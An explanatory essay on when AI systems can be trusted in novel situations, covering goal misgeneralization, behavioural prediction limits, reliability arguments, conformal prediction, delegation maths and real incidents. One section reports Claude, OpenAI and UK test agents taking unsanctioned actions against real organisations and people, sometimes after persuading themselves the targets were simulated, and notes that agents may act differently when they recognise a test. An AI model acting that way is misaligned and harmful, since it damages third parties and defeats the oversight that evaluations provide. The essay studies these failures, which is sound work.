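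An agent with the wrong aim can do more damage than an incompetent one. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it could learn the order by following an expert bot. When they paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot and lost points at sphere after sphere. It could see its losses, so it had the information to tell that the bot was a bad guide. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this game, so the agent that competently followed the wrong bot did worse than one that failed to act.

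These agents were small and played simple games, but researchers have not solved the problem since. Brown and Young (2026) wrote in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that the field still lacks a principled understanding of how agents generalise from their training history. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some in one stage and some in two, and then offered them pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training. A simple ranking of the objects, fitted to some of the pairs, correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the rest. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second stage had rewarded something else.

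Brown and Young developed a method that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, and report that it works well even for kinds of training it was not fitted to. This success may not carry over to other systems. Their agents followed shape more than colour, but in a similar maze, an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line followed colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Someone who generalised from either result would have been wrong about the other agent.

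Language models have a related problem. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses findings that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples, such as harmful advice, can make it misbehave across many unrelated subjects. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a milder case, in which a language-model agent navigated simple mazes. The agent succeeded every time it needed a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the key still influenced the agent's behavior, even though it was useless. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions did not fully suppress this association.

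### How far past behaviour predicts new behaviour

People might hope to learn from an agent's behaviour whether its aim differs from the intended one. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much an observer can learn this way. They assume a competent agent whose decisions follow from an internal causal model that correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the conditions where people have observed the agent. The observer sees all the decisions and outcomes but not the model.

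In the researchers' example, a medical AI system chooses between drugs A and B for patients whose blood pressure also affects the disease. A hospital then wants to use the system for patients who take another drug that improves their blood pressure. The researchers describe two internal models that agree on everything observed so far but disagree about these new patients.

| Share of patients with a good outcome | Drug A | Drug B |
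|---|---|---|
| Patients observed so far, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, if the system has the first model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, if the system has the second model | 80% | 40% |

With the first model, the system would give the new patients drug B, and with the second it would give them drug A. Both models fit the records because only 40% of past patients had good blood pressure to begin with. The records show how these patients respond, but not how the other 60% would respond once a drug had improved their blood pressure. The observer can't tell which model the system has, so they can't tell which drug it will give.

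Past behaviour still gives some information. On a scale where 100 points would mean that drug B always works and drug A never does, the system's estimate of B's advantage must lie between −40 and +80 points. The lowest possible value is

P(good blood pressure and good outcome with B) + P(good blood pressure and bad outcome with A) − 1

which is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. An observer can rule out drug A only if this value is above zero. If the drugs worked as they do in the records for people with good blood pressure, more than two thirds of past patients would need to have had it. An agent's behaviour is therefore easier to predict in new conditions that were already common among the old ones, and harder in the unusual conditions for which people most want a prediction.

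The range also widens when the observer knows less. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer cannot rule out any decision if the agent knows only that something has changed and nobody has specified how. If the agent has learned a substitute for the intended goal, the range depends on how closely the two are related. For example, when the system counts a patient as healthy at least 90% of the time that the hospital's measure does, the range grows to between −64 and +82 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the range covers every possible value, and the observer can learn nothing about the decision from past behaviour.

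These are limits on what anyone can learn from behaviour alone. The observer can learn more if they also know, for example, that no hidden factor links blood pressure to the outcome. Bellot and colleagues suggest that their results strengthen the case for designing or reading a system's internal model instead of inferring it from behaviour.

### Sound reasoning about the wrong situation

A system with good aims and a good causal model can still act harmfully if it is wrong about where it is. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models acted against the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The models' instructions wrongly stated that they were in a simulation without internet access, and for most of each test they treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

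One model correctly concluded that its action would be unacceptable if the systems were real, but then persuaded itself that they were not and acted on that false belief. Richens and Everitt's theorems do not cover this kind of failure because they assume that the agent knows what has changed.

An agent's decision can depend heavily on how sure it is that it is in a simulation. Suppose, for illustration, that finishing an exercise is worth 1 point and that the same action would do 50 points of harm in the real world. An agent that is 99% sure it is in a simulation expects 0.5 points of harm and goes ahead. At 95%, it expects 2.5 points and stops. Better knowledge of consequences would make the estimate of 50 points more accurate, but with these numbers the agent goes ahead only if it is more than 98% sure that it is in a simulation.

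A false premise explains only part of what the models did. An older model recognised that it had reached real systems but carried on, in some runs because it assumed they must be part of the exercise. The newest model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, though later than Anthropic wanted. Anthropic says it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and cautions that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. It considers them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though as the developer it has an interest in that judgement.

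Outside investigators have not settled how general this explanation is. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated an unsanctioned attack on the company Hugging Face. Anthropic distinguishes its own incidents from that one. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, also found its test agents taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), the institute is still unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. If investigators with the full records can't tell whether an agent acted from a false belief or a bad aim, people who see only the outcome probably can't either.

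### What understanding leaves open

An adviser on the pneumonia ward needs to predict what will happen to each patient with and without the bed, and to compare this with what would happen under ordinary care. Causal understanding can supply both the predictions and the comparison, and the theorem about harm suggests that no fixed score can reliably replace the comparison. Better understanding could also help with false premises, because whether a target is real is a question of fact.

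A system's aims have to come from something other than its knowledge of what would happen. Somebody has to decide whose outcomes count, what the default is and how much weight harm should get. A system can also know what its developers want without acting on it. Developers therefore have to instil those aims by means other than telling it, such as training that includes the reasons for them, and then check whether they succeeded.

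Even so, an aim such as "leave no patient worse off" is of little use to a system that can't work out how a patient would have fared otherwise.

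## Trusting a system on its record alone

People rely every day on machines that cannot work out what would have happened to someone in different circumstances. A factory manager trusts a bottling machine because it fills bottles correctly, without asking whether it understands its task. Those who think tested reliability is enough would treat AI systems the same way, since what matters to a patient is whether the diagnosis is right. Queloz and Beckmann attribute this view to the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who argued in 2020 against the demand for interpretable machine learning, and to the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, citing a 2025 interview.

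### Machines and medicines

If a bottling machine has filled 3,000 bottles in a row without a fault, its fault rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, because a machine with a fault rate of 1 in 1,000 would do this only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That record is a guide to the next bottle only if conditions stay the same. The factory keeps them the same by ordering identical bottles, holding the syrup at one temperature and calling a mechanic when something changes, but a hospital can't control its patients in this way.

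Doctors often rely on records without knowing why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and psychiatrists are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. Plausible theories have also done harm. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast and the muscles beneath it, believing that taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials later showed that less drastic operations worked as well. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer to protect them, but the participants developed the disease more often than the comparison group. In both cases, doctors discovered the mistake only by comparing patients' outcomes.

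London adds in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that statistical methods often do better than clinicians, but that professionals routinely overestimate their own judgement, which is usually the alternative, and undervalue the methods.

On this view, the asthma rule shows only that it is dangerous to use a system for a task nobody has tested it on. The remedy is to test an AI system for each use, as with a drug, and approve it only for the uses in which it has done well.

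Supporters of this view also argue that insisting on readable systems can lead to deaths. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, respond to the charge that putting interpretability ahead of accuracy may be a "lethal prejudice". They argue that clinicians may prefer a readable system to a more accurate opaque one, which gives designers a reason to build the readable one. Suppose an opaque system is right 95% of the time, a readable one 90% and doctors on their own 80%. If doctors always follow the readable system, they are right 90% of the time. If they follow the opaque one in only half of their cases, chosen at random, and use their own judgement in the rest, they are right 87.5% of the time. This reply depends on how doctors behave, and a hospital could instead try to persuade them to trust the more accurate system.

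### Reliable processes

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, give the view a philosophical basis. Computer simulations involve more steps than anyone could ever check, so scientists could not trust them at all if trust required checking every step. Durán and Formanek instead use the philosopher Alvin Goldman's standard, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, but a good cup from an unreliable machine is no reason to expect a second.

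Goldman did not require anyone to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that researchers must be able to give reasons for thinking so, and they list four sources of such reasons:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether models built in different ways give the same result.
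- **Track record.** They look at earlier successes and failures.
- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this rather weak on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Durán has since extended the account beyond simulations, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies it to medical AI, arguing that reliability gives people reason to trust a system they cannot see into. But some of these sources of reliability are weaker for systems that learn from data. Verification can check a weather simulation against the equations scientists wrote down, but nobody writes down what a trained network should compute, so there is much less to check it against. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence if they learned from the same records. In the pneumonia research, three different methods all learned the same misleading pattern about asthma.

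Durán and Formanek say a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one, other things being equal. Whether this applies to an unusual case depends on what counts as similar.

### Which past cases count as similar?

Queloz and Beckmann imagine a doctor who consults an AI system about a perplexing patient and receives an intriguing diagnosis. A high benchmark score does not settle whether she should accept it, since a system can score well by using shortcuts. The system's record on similar patients is also hard to use. She consulted it because this patient was unusual, and which earlier patients were similar depends on how the disease works, which she is trying to find out.

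Suppose her patient is 44, takes drugs that suppress the immune system and has just returned from the tropics.

| Invented record of a diagnostic system | Patients | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 95% |
| People in their forties | 1,500 | 97% |
| People taking drugs that suppress the immune system | 200 | 70% |
| People who recently returned from the tropics | 150 | 88% |
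| People in all three groups | 3 | 2 of 3 |

The patient belongs to every group in the table. If the system recognises the disease by a fever that the drugs suppress, the doctor should rely on the 70% figure. If the disease causes no fever, the drugs may make no difference, and one of the higher figures may be a better guide. The last group matches her patient most closely, but she can learn almost nothing from three cases. Philosophers of probability call the difficulty of choosing among such groups the reference class problem.

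Better records would solve part of the problem. With enough patients, a statistician could find out which recorded features are associated with the system's mistakes, without any theory of the disease. But even the best records would not help with a drug that nobody has taken.

### Understanding under another name

Queloz and Beckmann then suppose that the doctor stops relying on past scores and looks for a property that separates the system's reliable answers from the others, while avoiding the word "understanding". She might check whether its answers change when a cause of the disease changes, whether they stay the same when irrelevant details change, whether its diagnosis fits its predictions about the course of the illness, or whether it has found a rule that covers many cases. Philosophers have proposed each of these abilities as a mark of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann conclude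 that the doctor has brought the concept back without naming it, and they call this the reintroduction argument.

This is a good argument against anyone who thinks it pointless to ask how a system reaches its answers. It is less convincing as an argument that a reliable system must understand its subject. A spring scale responds to weight but not to colour or shape, and it correctly weighs objects that nobody has weighed before. It passes at least two of the doctor's checks, but hardly anyone would say that it understands weight. Queloz and Beckmann could reply that understanding comes in degrees, is always relative to a task and requires only that a sound mechanism control the answer. But someone who trusts records could accept all this and call such a mechanism a reliable process.

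The problem of similar cases shows even less about the system, since it requires only that somebody know which differences between patients matter, and this could be a person. If a specialist knows that the drugs hide the fever, she can tell the doctor to go by the 70%, even if the system understands nothing. Drug labels similarly warn doctors about patients whom the trials left out.

In the remaining cases, such as a new disease, no person knows which differences matter, and evidence from inside the system could add something that past scores cannot. Queloz and Beckmann describe research showing that Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for sums with months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts that to February. Someone who knows this has good reason to expect correct answers to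 sums that nobody has tested, as long as the model keeps using that mechanism and the mechanism determines the answer.

Queloz and Beckmann offer no comparable evidence from medicine. Their medical example is the traced preeclampsia diagnosis, which they say can support trust only for that type of diagnosis in that type of case. They accept that, without tools for looking inside a system, people can learn something by testing it on difficult new cases and changing details that should or should not affect its answer. People who rely on records would recommend many of the same tests. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much weight to give evidence from inside a system, and most hospitals today have little such evidence.

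### What trials, tests and guarantees assume

A randomised trial can show that a system does harm without anyone knowing why. On the invented ward, a tenth of the patients have asthma. Withholding intensive care from all of them would raise their death rate from 6% to 25%, and the whole ward's from about 9.1% to 11.0%. Suppose a trial assigns patients at random either to this policy or to ordinary care. If researchers compare only total deaths, they need about 3,900 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If they suspect that asthma matters and compare asthmatics separately, they need only about 53 asthmatics in each group. That takes some 530 patients per group, about a seventh as many.

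Applying a trial's result elsewhere requires assuming that future patients and hospitals resemble those in the trial in everything that changes the effect. A trial that compared two ways of allocating beds, only in hospitals with intensive care units, would not show how a system performs in hospitals without them.

Varied testing reduces this problem by trying many conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen combinations cover every pair of settings. Testing those six, with enough repeats to measure the error rate in each, is sufficient if failures depend on no more than two conditions at once and testers haven't left out a condition that matters. Testers must also assume that the system behaves as it would in real use, which is safer to assume of a bottling machine than of an agent that may recognise a test.

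Conformal prediction attaches an error guarantee to any predictor, however it works. Suppose a system predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital. Staff take 99 past patients whose records were not used to train it, and rank them by how far off each prediction was. If the 90th smallest error is 4 days, they report each new prediction as a range, 4 days either way. These ranges will contain the true length of stay at least 90% of the time.

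The reason is that, if the new patient is just like the other 99 as far as anyone can tell, her error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, with n past cases and a permitted error rate of α, one uses the error in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

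Statisticians call the assumption behind this exchangeability. It means that if somebody shuffled the 100 patients, their data would give no clue about which one was new. The assumption requires no knowledge of pneumonia, but it fails if the hospital starts to discharge patients earlier. The staff would still report 90% ranges, but the guarantee would no longer hold. Some versions of the method adjust for a changed mix of patients by giving more weight to the kinds of past cases that are now more common. They require someone to know how the mix has changed, and they assume that outcomes for each kind of patient have stayed the same.

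The guarantee also holds only on average across all patients. If a tenth of the patients had asthma, the ranges could be wrong for all of them and right for everyone else, and the 90% guarantee would still hold. The staff could calculate separate ranges for asthmatics, but only if somebody had thought of asthma. Guaranteeing 90% for a group also takes at least nine past cases from that group. With three, as in the diagnostic record, the method can guarantee 90% only by giving a range that includes every possible answer.

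### Three grounds for trust

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) distinguishes understanding how a model works from explaining how the world works. Having good evidence that a model is reliable is different from both, and a person can have any one of the three without the others.

| | Does the system understand its subject? | Do people understand the system? | Is there good evidence that it is reliable? |
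|---|---|---|---|
| Bottling machine | No | Yes | Yes |
| Asthma rule, for predicting deaths under usual care | No | Yes | Yes |
| Asthma rule, for deciding whom to send home | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaFold, for the shapes of familiar kinds of protein | Unclear | Only partly | Yes |
| Taxi model trained on random walks, with frequent detours | It has a good map | Partly, after much research | No, it often fails |

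Arguments about "explainable AI" usually concern whether people understand the system, which they can do even if the system itself understands nothing. Justifying trust by the system's own understanding requires a different kind of evidence. In practice, people deciding whether to rely on a system need good evidence that it is reliable for the task at hand. Both kinds of understanding are useful because they help people judge how far that evidence extends, as reading the asthma rule did for the doctors in the pneumonia project.

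Researchers disagree, however, about the benefits of understanding a system. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, treats opacity in medical AI as a problem only to the extent that it makes systems less likely to work in new places or worsens the decisions doctors make with them. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate together. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports the objection by Boris Babic and colleagues that such an explanation is a second, simpler model, while the opaque model still makes the decision.

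Sometimes nobody can explain the system in the time available. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) models explanation as a search for an idea that both parties already know and that the explainer can connect to the new one. If the explainer knows N ideas and the listener shares K of them, the search takes N / (K + 1) attempts on average. With 100 ideas, that is 20 attempts if they share four and 50 if they share only one. A busy doctor may sensibly give up before the search succeeds, even if everyone is honest and communicates perfectly. Truong and colleagues conclude that people will then have to rely on trust. They consider trust a poor substitute for explanation because people who merely trust a result cannot adapt it to a new case, and they warn that people may come to trust language models because of convincing but false explanations.

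### Whose reliability, and how much?

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept much of Durán and Formanek's account but object that a system is not equally reliable for all its users. They discuss a robot that helps police search buildings for radioactive material. When its screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may feel certain that there is a door, while an engineer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot also draws a radiation map, which is designed for radiation from solid objects. An officer who doesn't know this could be in danger in a contaminated laboratory, where radiation may come from other sources. According to Schmidt and Blatt, Durán seems to have accepted in 2025 that the process people rely on includes its social and technical setting.

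They also argue that the required level of reliability rises with the stakes. Someone who remembers that her bank opens on Saturdays can rely on her memory if a mistake would mean a small fine, but should check if it would be disastrous. If wrong advice does 19 times as much harm as right advice does good, following the advice does more good than harm on average only if it is right more than 95% of the time. A run of 59 correct answers would be reasonable evidence of that. If wrong advice does 999 times as much harm, the advice must be right more than 99.9% of the time, and similar evidence would take about 3,000 correct answers in a row. Unusual and dangerous cases rarely provide that many. Páez (2019) argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that people may not trust even an accurate system with a clear explanation, because trusting it means deciding to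 act, and that depends on how much risk they are willing to take.

Most users cannot judge any of this themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it for them. The certifiers would need to know the system's main parts, the problems its developers expect and what the developers have done about them. Without some knowledge of how a system works, they would not know what kinds of error to look for. Schmidt and Blatt therefore think relying on records can reduce the need for transparency but not remove it.

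Blackman (2025) reviews the medical literature on both sides and finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI systems that lack an explanation. A doctor who reviews a system's advice can compare it with what she knows about the patient, so she may notice that the case is unlike those in the system's record.

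## Handing high-stakes decisions to AI

A hospital that lets an AI system decide on its own may make fewer mistakes with ordinary patients, but it no longer has a doctor who might notice that a patient is unlike those in the system's record. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often novel cases occur, how much harm a mistake does in them, and whether anyone recognizes them in time.

### Half the errors and almost twice the damage

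The figures in this example are fictitious. Either a system or a human can do a job, and an error in a novel case does 20 times as much harm as an error in a familiar one.

| Invented figures | Share of cases | System's error rate | Human's error rate | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases | 99% | 1% | 3% | 1 |
| Novel cases | 1% | 60% | 20% | 20 |

The system errs in 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 60% = 1.59% of cases and the human in 0.99 × 3% + 0.01 × 20% = 3.17%, so the system makes about half as many errors. But its average damage per case is 0.99 × 0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.60 × 20 = 0.130, compared with 0.99 × 0.03 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.20 × 20 = 0.070 for the human. More than 90% of the system's damage comes from the 1% of cases in which it errs 60% of the time and each error does 20 times as much damage.

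An ordinary test would probably not reveal this. If it contained only familiar cases, the system would make a third as many errors as the human. Even if it included novel cases at their true rate, a simple count would still show the system making half as many errors as the human.

Suppose the system recognises 80% of the novel cases and passes them to the human, and never passes on a familiar one. The familiar cases still add 0.0099 to the expected loss. The novel cases it misses add 0.002 × 0.60 × 20 = 0.024, and those the human decides add 0.008 × 0.20 × 20 = 0.032. The total is 0.066, slightly less than if the human decided every case.

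| Average damage per case | System alone | Human alone | System that hands over 80% of novel cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures as above | 0.130 | 0.070 | 0.066 |
| Only 1 case in 1,000 is novel | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.016 |
| 1 case in 20 is novel | 0.610 | 0.229 | 0.290 |
| Errors in novel cases cost 4 | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| Errors in novel cases cost 100 | 0.610 | 0.230 | 0.290 |

If p is the share of novel cases, c the cost of an error in them and d the share of them that the system notices, then handing over beats the human alone when

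0.02 × (1 − p) > 0.4 × p × c × (1 − d)

The left side is the system's gain on familiar cases, where it errs 2 points less often than the human. The right side is its loss on novel cases that nobody notices, where it errs 40 points more often. With the original figures, the system has to detect just over 75% of novel cases for the gain to exceed the loss. That share rises to more than 95% if one case in 20 is novel, and falls to zero if only one in 1,000 is.

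False alarms affect the human's workload more than the damage. If the system also passed on 5% of the familiar cases, the damage would rise only from 0.066 to 0.067. But the human would receive about 58 cases in every thousand, only 8 of them novel, and might stop looking at them carefully.

The share of novel cases is the hardest number to find. With these figures, the system alone does less damage than the human only if fewer than about one case in 400 is novel. A hospital would need thousands of cases to estimate a share that small, and it would have to recognise the novel ones to count them.

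Causal understanding could change the conclusion by lowering the system's 60% error rate in novel cases. At 30%, the system would do about as much damage as the human, even if it never recognised a case as novel. It would not have to match the human's 20% error rate, because it does better on all other cases. Designers can therefore make delegation safer by improving the system's judgement in novel cases or by getting it to pass more of them to a human.

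### Noticing that a case is novel

Many designers add a detector that flags inputs that look unfamiliar. Some detectors use the system's confidence. A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and the detector flags the input if even the highest probability is low. Others use the system's features, the numbers it computes from an input before it produces an answer, and flag the input if these are far from the features of the training examples.

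Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a system's confidence doesn't measure how novel an input is. Low confidence means the system cannot choose among its available answers, which also happens with familiar but ambiguous inputs. A system can also be highly confident about an unfamiliar input. For example, a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the aeroplane happens to have a feature that the classifier uses to distinguish them.

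The features have a similar weakness, because a system learns only the distinctions its task requires. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then checked whether a detector could tell that pictures of dogs were new. Its AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. They also trained a detector on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, which a designer could not do in practice. It still could not separate them cleanly when the unfamiliar pictures were hard, which suggests that the features lacked some of the necessary information. Larger models and more data did not remove the problem. Li and colleagues accept that detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, and their experiments concern images, so the weakness may be milder in other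 fields.

A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would also have missed the danger on the pneumonia ward, because the patients were familiar and only the use of the prediction was new. Conversely, a new make of X-ray machine could make every image look unfamiliar without changing any diagnosis.

Language models can also say that they don't know, which researchers call abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025) counts a response as abstention if the model admits that it does not know, expresses high uncertainty or points out a flaw in the question. It concludes that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models represent internally whether a problem can be solved, but fail to abstain when it can't. In Queloz and Beckmann's terms, the models have some understanding, but it only weakly influences their answers. This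 is fairly encouraging, because developers can try to strengthen a signal that already exists, and the paper proposes a way to do so.

These results date from 2025, and newer models may abstain more readily. They also concern questions that nobody could answer, whereas a novel patient usually has a correct diagnosis. A model could learn to reject unanswerable questions and still be overconfident about such a patient.

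A system's stated confidence can also become inaccurate when the system is used in a new place. Suppose that half the patients a system scores at one hospital have a certain disease, and that when it reports a 90% chance, it is right 90% of the time. In those cases, the signs it relies on have raised the odds from 1:1 to 9:1. At another hospital, only one patient in ten has the disease. The same signs raise the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, so the true chance is 50%, but the system still reports 90%. Staff who know how common the disease is can correct for this. Correcting is harder if the relationship between the signs and the disease has also changed, for instance because doctors now order a certain test for everyone.

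Language models may fail with little warning. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, describes them as fairly resilient to mild shifts in their input because they have trained on so much text. Under severe shifts, such as a switch to another language or highly specialised jargon, their performance can drop abruptly. A hospital whose system had handled a series of small changes well could therefore be misled about how it would handle a large one.

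### When nobody notices the change

A good causal model does not solve this problem, because Richens and Everitt's guarantee holds only for an agent that knows what has changed. In the invented ward, 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 25% without it. Suppose a fault makes the unit's ventilators useless, so that 25% of the asthmatics admitted to it die, while a neighbouring hospital has a working unit with free beds. An adviser with a perfect model would send every asthmatic there if anyone told it about the fault. Otherwise it would keep admitting them to the faulty unit, which was the right decision before the fault.

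The adviser might infer the fault from the deaths. If it starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that such a fault has occurred, each death multiplies those odds by five, because a patient is five times as likely to die with the fault (25%) as without it (5%). Each survival lowers the odds by about a fifth, because the chance of survival is 75% with the fault and 95% without it. On average, the odds become even after about 30 patients. By then, about six people have died who would have lived in the other hospital, whereas a nurse who saw a warning light could have told the adviser about the fault on the first morning.

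This adviser's model at least has a variable for broken ventilators. Without that variable, the adviser would treat each death as one of the expected 5%, and no number of deaths would lead it to the right explanation. Causal knowledge does help the designers, since anyone who knows why intensive care works can see that the adviser should receive readings from the ventilators.

### A car that misread a collision

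On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the driverless car steered to the right and braked hard but still hit her.

After a collision, the car's software in many cases moves the car out of traffic, and in others it keeps the car where it is, depending on what the car hit, where the impact was and how severe it seems. The software wrongly classified this impact as a side collision, so after first stopping, the car tried to pull over with the woman underneath it. It dragged her about 20 feet, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) released. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes the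 engineering firm Exponent's findings that the woman had dropped out of view of the car's laser sensor and that the car failed to register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

Getting out of traffic is usually sensible after a side collision, but here the rule received a false description of the situation, much as the adviser on the ward did. The rule was also the kind of safe default that people rely on when they don't expect a system to understand much, and it wasn't safe in every case.

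The company's driving record was unlikely to reveal the flaw. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles, and none had previously been involved in injuring a pedestrian. The chance of even one such collision over that distance was between about 5% and 39%. After the accident, Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing past driving data and running simulations to find out when it might happen again. Engineers could have run similar simulations beforehand, but only if they had thought of a person lying beneath the car.

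Cruise wrote a software update that would have kept the car where it was. After stopping its driverless fleet, it installed the update first in test cars with a human supervisor. The update fixed the failure that had occurred, but this gave no evidence about failures nobody had yet encountered.

The accident does not show that people handle such moments better. The Nissan's driver hit the woman first and then fled.

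### Robotaxis in a power cut

In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, where Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, operates. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that a move is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but they sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog built up, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service in the area and told the cars to pull over and park.

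These cars had noticed that something was unusual and had asked for help, as a cautious designer would want. The trouble was that they all asked at about the same time. In the delegation example, novel cases arrive one by one and the human always has time for them. Suppose instead that a company has 1,000 cars, each of which normally asks for help once every five hours, and staff who can answer 600 requests an hour. Staff can easily handle the usual 200 an hour. If a power cut makes every car ask twice an hour, 1,400 requests are still waiting after the first hour, and a car that asks then will wait more than two hours. (These figures are invented, as Waymo did not publish the number of requests or the length of the delays.)

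Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut knocked out mobile phone networks, and raises the prospect of hundreds of stalled robotaxis in an earthquake, flood or fire. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who help one car at a time may struggle in that situation, because they might have to move certain cars before others can leave.

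Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This reduces the queue by removing some human checks. It is probably the right choice for dark traffic lights, which the cars had already handled thousands of times, but it would be riskier in an emergency where the cars' judgement was poor.

### A sepsis alarm at new hospitals

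Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In 2018 Epic, a large supplier of health record software, released a model to predict it, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that its AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation. At the hospital's alarm threshold, the model detected 33% of the 2,552 sepsis cases, and roughly seven out of eight alarms were false.

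Part of the gap comes from how each side defined sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher did not dispute Epic's analysis but considered its definition, which relied on billing codes, too imprecise to be useful to patients. The definition can't explain everything, though, because when Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) applied one clinical definition at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the same model's AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

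They suggest that the original model performed poorly partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the order can predict sepsis without telling the doctor anything new. How well this shortcut works presumably depends on when the doctors at each hospital order the drugs.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each of the four health systems adjusted using its own past patients. The new version did better than the original at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, but its scores were still not comparable between sites. On the model's scale of 0 to 100, Michigan had to raise an alarm at 14 to catch 60% of cases, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold might miss many of its patients with sepsis. Between 74% and 87% of the alarms were false, and when the researchers counted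 only sepsis that began within four hours, staff would have had to check 24 to 69 alarms to find one case.

Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients. This is good advice where cases are frequent and outcomes are known within days, because the hospital can soon learn how well the model works there. It doesn't help with rare events, such as a person trapped under a car.

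### What a delegator could ask for

Anyone deciding whether to hand over decisions could start by testing the system under altered conditions, which produces novel cases far faster than ordinary use. In the invented example, 20 altered cases would probably be enough to show that the system errs much more often than the human, with about 12 errors against 4. Ordinary use would take about 2,000 cases to supply 20 novel ones. But testers can only alter conditions they think of, and an agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. Checking the system's explanations against its behaviour can suggest further conditions to alter, though someone who knows the subject still has to judge whether the system's reasons are sound.

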